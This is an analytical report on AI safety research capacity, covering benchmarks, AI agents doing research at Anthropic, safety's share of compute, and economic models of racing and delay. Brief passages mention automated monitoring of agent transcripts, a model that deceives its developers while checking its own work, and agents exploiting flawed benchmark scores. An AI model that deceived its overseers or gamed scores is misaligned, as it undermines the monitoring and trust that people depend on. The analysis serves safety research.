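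The agent benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising safe records. Among the first seven models, those that did well on one of these measures seemed to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but among all 18 the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues calculated that a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. That is a good reason to be careful with any single figure from a small group of models, such as the 26 that Ren and colleagues used.

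Capability progress alone doesn't seem to make models safe reliably, so extra safety researchers could still make a difference. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared newer models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, including by 14.9 percentage points for GPT and 22.8 for Grok. Greater ability can also create new dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a model that is good at teaching chemistry can also help someone do harm with it.

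Safety work seems to have an effect of its own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training models specifically for safe behaviour made them much less vulnerable than greater general capability alone would predict. The size of that gain is uncertain because, according to the review, several of the field's most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks.

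## How AI labour and computing power affect the balance

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees were technical, there were about 12 agents per technical employee. The safety share counts only people, so it doesn't reflect what the agents work on.

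Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and an AI agent does a quarter as much work as a person. If each safety researcher runs two agents and each capability researcher runs 12, safety has 10% of the people but only 4% of the research effort. The company could raise safety's share of the effort without moving any researchers, by giving its safety teams more agents and chips.

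### How much of the research AI systems do

In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates AI's role in the company's AI research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude worked at this level on 26% of the research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

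Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents into 378 detailed categories, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A model's estimate of its own contribution may be wrong, and a second copy may well make the same mistake.

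The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. METR studied that question at Anthropic from August to October, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

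Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

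Faster coding can speed up research only to a limited extent. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, coding eight times as fast would raise their output by 78%, and even instant coding could only double it. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR on Anthropic's productivity discussed this simple case. Kwa notes that his own modelling is a personal opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

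### Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within research done by AI, safety's share was about 12%.

Together these figures imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of all research compute, since 12% of half is 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining three quarters was 4%. Large training runs may explain the gap, because they use a great deal of compute and mostly serve capability work.

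Anthropic calls both figures conservative. When work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work, and it left out the computing power that runs its safety classifiers. The first choice could make a large difference. If 10% of research compute served both aims equally and Anthropic had counted half of it as safety work, safety's share would have been 11% instead of 6%. But Anthropic also decided which projects counted as safety work, and a generous definition would have inflated safety's share.

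The 6% excludes computing power that serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. If research used all the rest, safety would get roughly 4% of the company's total. The 5% to 10% in OpenAI's shift of computing power to safety is a share of a different total, so the two figures can't be compared to tell which company does more.

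A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a company's 100 units of research compute, and the company then starts a pre-training run that needs another 50. Safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, even though safety researchers still use the same amount of compute. Anthropic's safety share could fall this way when its next large run begins in January.

The 6% figure also doesn't measure effort very well. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less computing power than frontier training and depends more on human expertise. The figure also comes from a week in July, before the company moved staff to safety in August and November, so comparing it with the share of staff now working on safety would be misleading.

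These are still better figures than any other frontier company has published. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify them. If it repeats the measurement every few months with the same rules, the trend will be more informative than any single result. Comparing companies would require them all to classify work the same way, and no standard method exists yet.

### AI agents that do safety research

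In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and tried again. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The agents got about four times as far as the two people but worked about ten times as many hours, so the people made more progress per hour. Cost and speed matter more than hours, though. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, which is close to the combined weekly cost of two researchers who each earn $500,000 a year (about $19,000). Nine agents working without a break can also put in 800 hours in under four days.

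This problem suited agents because it had a score, so an agent could try an idea, see whether the gap had narrowed and keep what worked. Many safety problems lack such a score or have a flawed one, such as R-Judge's F1, that nine agents could quickly learn to exploit.

Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported another test in August 2026. AI agents mitigated ten target failures, and 28 human researchers covered seven. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, and the totals alone can't show that the agents were better, because one side might have had more time, more computing power or easier failures to fix.

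Agents have done worse when experts judged the research as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave Claude agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their question harshly. Still, the result is consistent with the April test, in which the agents did well once people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

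### Is a human safety researcher worth more or less?

If agents can do the engineering but people must judge the results, good judges become the scarce resource. He et al. (July 2026) identify human review as a bottleneck.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on a project, 30 of them building and running the experiments and 10 choosing the question and checking the answer. If AI agents take over the experiments, she can finish four projects a week instead of one. But she didn't run the experiments herself, so checking them may take longer. If choosing and checking now take 20 hours, she finishes two projects a week, and automation has still doubled her value to her employer.

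Engineers whose main skill is running experiments that someone else designed are in a worse position, because agents can increasingly do that work. Many fellowship graduates start with this kind of work. Agents also compete with these graduates for supervision, which was already scarce before automated research. A senior researcher who can oversee either three juniors or 30 agents may choose the agents, and the field would then train fewer people to replace senior researchers.

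If AI agents learn to choose questions and check answers as well as the best people do, an extra human researcher will add little. People would still have reason to do some of the checking of AI systems themselves, because a model that deceives its developers could also be checking its own work.

Companies already rely heavily on AI to monitor AI agents. Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. If each transcript took an hour to read, the 50 would occupy slightly more than one person, while all 100,000 would require 2,500 people, about as many as Anthropic's entire technical staff. More reviewers would help, but no plausible number could replace the automated filter.

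Automation helps capability researchers too, and this may matter more than its effect on any one safety researcher. The amount of safety research finished before AI reaches a given level is roughly

output = k × L^λ × t

which is the earlier formula for research output multiplied by t, the time until AI reaches that level. If capability progress doubles in speed, t halves. At λ = 0.5, safety would need four times as many people to finish the same work in time. If AI also makes each safety researcher 1.5 times as productive, it needs about 1.8 times as many.

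It is unclear whether safety or capability research gains more from AI agents. Agents do best on problems where results can be scored reliably, and capability research has more of these. But at Anthropic, safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research was twice its share of research compute overall, so safety researchers there do not seem to have been slow to use agents.

### Where more safety compute would come from

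Computing power for safety has to come from capability research or from serving customers. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Policy would encourage a company that crossed one to move computing power and talent to safety research or to serving customers.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should pay for extra safety research. He models one company during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The company divides its computing power K into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety therefore starts with 9% of research compute, more than the 6% Anthropic measured. Capability grows at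 the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

where φ(F) is how productive research becomes with the help of a model at level F. It rises tenfold over the period, and K doubles every six months. The exponent of 0.5 means that halving the research share cuts the pace to 71%. At full speed the takeoff takes 18 months. With half the research share it takes 22 months, instead of the 25 or so one might expect, because the company reaches the later stages when it owns more chips.

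Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which grows each month by

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns something just from watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%. Knowledge then reduces the danger of losing control of AI:

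hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger from having a model of that ability in use, and k is the danger from training a more capable one. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been.

Taking computing power from capability research removes about 25% more danger than taking the same amount from customers, because it also gives knowledge more time to build up. But it makes customers wait longer for better models, and possibly also for the chips that capability research would free at the end of the takeoff. If customers could use all those chips immediately, it is better to take a little computing power from customers now. If they could use none of the chips, some computing power should come from capability research as well.

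In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff. This lets the safety share rise to nearly 15% while capability research keeps its 50%. If the company spends more of the extra computing power early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Also cutting capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Early spending helps because knowledge gained in the first month protects against danger in every later month.

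The answer changes if capability research already uses more than about 64% of computing power, because cutting it then loses less time. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, at Anthropic, taking computing power from capability research would lose less time than taking it from elsewhere. But some of that 73% may be internal use other than research, which makes the conclusion less certain.

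### What happens when companies race

A company with rivals may respond to better safety by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three companies into the same kind of takeoff. Each chooses its own capability share, knowing that an earlier finish improves its chance of a commercial prize. A company's chance of winning is

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies)

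where T is the month in which it finishes and κ measures how much an early finish matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Let V be the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, the companies together would do best to slow down until

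V = r

where r is the cost of waiting, 0.25% a month. A racing company stops slowing much earlier, when

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and π is the prize's share of the companies' total potential gain, which Gan sets at a half. The waiting cost is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger. The other term is what a company gains by taking the prize from a rival. With three companies, the right side is 8.3% a month, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

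The table shows the results. The lengths for the two higher safety shares and for the rivals in the last row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Safety share | Capability share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with more safety | 10% | 59% | 17 months | 68% |
| The same, with much more safety | 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
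| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 5% | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 5% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One company nearly stops, two respond | 5% | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 20 months for the others | 57% |

Raising the safety share makes the race less dangerous, but the companies offset part of the gain by racing faster. The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed, but they speed up, so the probability falls only to 66%. Gan argues that the White House Accord would have a similar effect, because its audits might improve safety but it sets no limit on speed.

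One company that nearly stops capability research achieves 27% of the reduction that a rule applying the same share to all companies would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat but continue their capability research.

### How much rests on assumptions

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are judgements about a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. He chose the starting shares, the exponent of 0.5 and the size of the prize himself. He also reports results for a 25% probability of catastrophe and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

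The strength of the race, κ, is also an assumption. Gan chose it so that racing companies would put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore can't be evidence that competition explains why companies put so much computing power into it. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the 50% figure.

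The value of delay depends on another fitted number, the productivity of safety research. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan chose to apply it to a 12-month pause. The 47% and the 6% in the table depend on the assumption that a year's pause would help this much, so any doubt about that assumption applies to them too.

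Some of the qualitative results depend less on exact values. In all the main cases Gan tests, a rule that applies to all companies achieves more than restraint by a single company, and companies lose part of any safety gain by racing. Even these results could change, because they assume that companies can't react to one another month by month, that they earn nothing from customers along the way, and that foreign rivals don't respond. Neither model includes people, so a safety share of 25% means a quarter of the chips, whoever uses them.

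### Buying time or adding people

Scripps News reported that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for capability research on future models. Safety researchers may use the model straight away. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait slows capability research a little without slowing safety research. Suppose a company trains a better model every four months, and each one makes researchers 20% more productive than the last. A 14-day wait would then reduce capability output by about 2%, a 60-day wait by 8% and a 90-day wait by 12.5%. The wait also gives safety staff time to test a model before it helps to build its successor, which may matter more than the slowdown. If they find a fault in the first two weeks, the model won't yet have done any capability research through which the fault could spread to the next model.

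Delaying a whole training run gives safety researchers more time, and the formula for safety output gives the number of extra staff who would have the same effect. Suppose Anthropic's 250 safety staff, broadly defined, would otherwise have three years before AI reached some dangerous level. A six-week delay, as long as the one Anthropic announced in November, would let them do about 4% more work. Matching that would take 21 extra people if λ is 0.5, ten if λ is 1 and 57 if λ is 0.2.

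Anthropic's second round of moves brought in perhaps 140 people, which at λ = 0.5 would eventually raise its safety output by about 51%. The company would have to wait about 18 months to get the same gain from delay alone. Moving staff therefore looks much more effective than a short delay, provided the people stay, learn the work and get enough computing power.

Delay does better in Gan's race model. A 12-month delay by all companies reduces the probability of catastrophe to 47%, while five times as much safety compute reduces it only to 54%. This is mainly because half of the learning in the model comes with time alone, and because racing companies speed up when they become safer. Gan's model is the better guide if most safety knowledge comes from watching AI models in use or from experiments that must be done one after another. But if most of that knowledge comes from work that many people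 can share, such as fixing security flaws, the staff calculation is closer to the truth.

Delay can also do harm, because a company's present models remain in use and can cause damage while it waits. In the allocation model, slowing capability research stops being the more effective way to improve safety if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, the extra months add more danger than the extra knowledge removes. Delay therefore helps most when a company already has enough capable safety researchers to use the time.

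A company can move its own engineers to safety work without asking anyone. It can also delay its own training, but its rivals' safety researchers get no extra time unless the rivals slow down too.
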